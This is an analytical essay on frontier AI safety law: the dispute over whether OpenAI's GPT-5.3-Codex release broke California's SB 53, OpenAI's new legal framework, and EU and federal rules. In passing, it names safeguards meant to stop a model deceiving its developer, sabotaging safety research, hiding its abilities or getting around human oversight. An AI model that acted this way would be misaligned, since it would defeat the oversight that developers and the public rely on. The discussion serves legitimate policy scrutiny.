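In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model the company treated as "high" risk for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* explains that the company had no definitive evidence the model had reached that level, so the rating was a precaution.

The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that its framework required. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework calls for protections when a model's cyber risk is high, meant to stop the model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project argued that SB 53 had made this promise legally binding.

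OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the extra protections were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI had given this interpretation in the safety report that accompanied GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its internal safety group had found no such autonomy in the model, so OpenAI believed the extra protections were not required.

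The critics rejected this defence. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and relied on substitutes. The Midas Project also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

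The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would not confirm or deny any investigation.

The critics' last point matters most for how the law works. Under SB 53, OpenAI could protect itself simply by amending its framework and publishing a justification. A company that calls its new reading a clarification avoids admitting that it has loosened anything. But if a court decided that the reading was a change, a paragraph in a safety report might not count as publishing a modified framework.

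The statute also leaves open how to read an ambiguous promise. SB 53 has no equivalent of the FTC's rule that a company is liable for any false meaning consumers could reasonably take from its words. Its good-faith exception applies to misleading statements, and the text doesn't extend it to failures to follow a framework. Vague wording will protect developers if courts give them the benefit of the doubt, but if courts side with the critics' reading, developers will be safer with clear promises that permit a great deal.

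In this dispute, either OpenAI promised safeguards that it didn't apply, or it worded a narrower promise so badly that outsiders misunderstood it. Neither is a case of promising less than it intended to do. The framework dated from April 2025, five months before Newsom signed SB 53, so OpenAI wasn't writing it for an existing law.

But the case also gives developers reason to write narrower promises and to be slower to declare a model dangerous. The Midas Project could not have made this complaint if OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex below high. The rating was a judgement call, and OpenAI chose the stricter answer. Karnofsky described the same pressure at Anthropic. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, thought compliance should have been easy. He said SB 53 sets a low "floor", since a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

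### OpenAI's second document

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that it is the company's framework under SB 53 and that its purpose is to meet "baseline legal requirements". The older Preparedness Framework remains in effect, and OpenAI said in the announcement that it includes "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements".

OpenAI says it does more than the law requires, and it describes some of these extra measures in a document written for another purpose. This is slack in the same sense as in the earlier cases, at least when measured against the legal document alone. Readers can still criticize the company if it doesn't follow the Preparedness Framework.

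The clause at issue in February does not appear in the new legal framework, which describes three tiers of cyber ability but doesn't list the safeguards a model must have at each one. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures, tailored to the model and how the company releases it. It also promises not to release a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. But OpenAI itself judges whether the risk is acceptable, so it would clearly break this promise only if it released a model it had judged too dangerous.

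OpenAI is vague even on topics that California's SB 53 requires developers to address. The third of the ten required topics is how a developer applies safeguards based on its test results, and OpenAI commits to less there than on any other topic. The law also requires developers to describe how they use third parties for assessment. OpenAI says only that it "may" seek input from external experts, though in 2023 it had promised that independent auditors would check its evaluations.

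OpenAI's text also seems narrower than the statute on internal use. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, such as the risk that a model gets around human oversight. OpenAI applies its processes to internal models "in some cases", and only for risks related to getting around oversight.

Other parts are at least as strong as before. The legal framework still compares a model's help with chemical and biological weapons to the tools available in 2021. In cybersecurity, a model can reach the top tier by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in "many" well-defended critical systems, a lower bar than the 2023 beta's "all software projects".

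The security section is precise and describes practices the company already has. OpenAI says that it encrypts unreleased model weights, requires several people to approve access, screens staff, limits what models can send out of their test environments, and has outside firms audit its controls. The company is much less definite about manipulation, where it calls its approach "exploratory", and about loss of control, where it says most of its tiers may change substantially.

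That pattern fits the model, in which a party that can predict its own conduct has little reason to promise less than it intends. OpenAI knows whether it encrypts its weights, but not what safeguards a model two years from now will need. However, uncertainty alone would produce the same text, because even a company with no fear of the law would find it easier to describe its current security measures than its future safeguards.

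The timing suggests that OpenAI may have written a looser legal document because of the February dispute, but it also had reasons unrelated to the dispute. It needed a document that would work under European rules, and it wanted to keep developing the Preparedness Framework as the science changed. If the framework were also its legal undertaking, each material change would have to go through the California procedure. Anthropic had separated its two policies before anyone accused it of violating SB 53, so a developer may do this without such an accusation.

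A developer that moves a promise to a voluntary document still faces some legal risk. SB 53's ban on misleading statements covers anything a developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, and the FTC can act against deceptive claims. OpenAI also writes that its legal framework and its Preparedness Framework "together" describe its practices, and the legal framework refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details about release decisions. A court might have to decide whether that makes parts of the Preparedness Framework enforceable.

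### A stronger minimum in Europe

The EU's AI Act imposes duties directly on companies that offer the most advanced models in Europe. They can meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of a voluntary Code of Practice, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. Models released before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, according to the site's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

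The Code calls for more specific content than SB 53 does. METR (2025) wrote a template for developers, based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter. It has sections on how a company decides that a risk is acceptable, when it expects its models to reach higher danger tiers, and how well its safeguards work. A developer that follows the template must make forecasts and judgements that outsiders can later compare with what happened.

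OpenAI's legal framework gives some evidence that detailed requirements produce firmer promises. For models covered by the EU rules, the company says it "will" update its risk report if it has reason to think its grounds for accepting a risk no longer hold. It also says it will consider every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, with exceptions such as when it plans to release a stronger model within a month. If it finds it has not followed the Code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct this. It makes no such promise for violations of SB 53, which doesn't require one.

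The Code also goes further on outside checks. It generally expects independent evaluators to test a model, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the developer has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to find any. The second exception is an escape clause that deals with the problem that made Karnofsky reluctant to promise outside reviews. It lets a developer commit to them without fearing that a shortage of reviewers will force it to break its promise. Like other escape clauses, it needs a reliable check that its condition has been met, in this case that the developer really looked for evaluators.

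OpenAI's statement that it "may" consult outsiders looks weak compared with this requirement, but it comes from a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for the Code. The full version may contain firmer commitments, so outsiders who measure slack from the summary alone could overestimate it.

The potential penalties are larger too. The AI Act allows fines on these developers of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is at least 15 times California's maximum for a single violation. OpenAI's European commitments are more definite than its Californian ones, even though simple hedging would lead to vaguer promises where penalties are higher. This is probably because a developer that follows the Code has less freedom to decide what to promise.

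Williams and Freund point out that New York's RAISE Act also builds on voluntary frameworks. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

In 2023 developers had some reason to fear that a voluntary promise would become the legal minimum for everyone. California instead holds each developer to its own framework, however strict or lenient, so a promise legally binds only the company that made it. Developers therefore have less reason to fear setting the standard for their industry, but more reason to fear binding themselves to limits their rivals don't face.

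### Developers that ask for stricter laws

In June 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic proposed federal rules that would go beyond publishing and following a framework, which suggests that they don't simply want as few enforceable duties as possible. OpenAI's plan includes an evaluator who would test advanced models but could not block their release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Eight days later Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests.

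Anthropic's proposal would give the government a decision that Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves to the company. This fits with Anthropic's objection to pausing alone, since a law would stop its competitors too, but is hard to reconcile with the idea that Anthropic avoids binding commitments in general.

Players in the laboratory games likewise gave more when a binding minimum applied to everyone. But they risked little by proposing a high minimum, whereas a company could suggest a strict rule to Congress, see it adopted, and later find it very expensive.

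Large developers may also have self-interested reasons to favour regulation. They can afford testing and lawyers more easily than smaller rivals can, and proposing a law earns them public credit even if Congress never passes it. Under OpenAI's version, the evaluator could not stop a release, so the company would keep control of the decision that matters most to its business.

The companies' positions on existing state laws are a better test, because those laws already restrict them. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a developer that wanted to escape its promises could support a weak federal law to replace it. Anthropic argues that Congress should override state laws on catastrophic AI risk only if the federal rules are at least as strict as the strongest measures in the company's own proposal. Even then, Anthropic wants Congress to override state laws only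 for the specific tasks that the federal government takes over, such as testing models or licensing evaluators.
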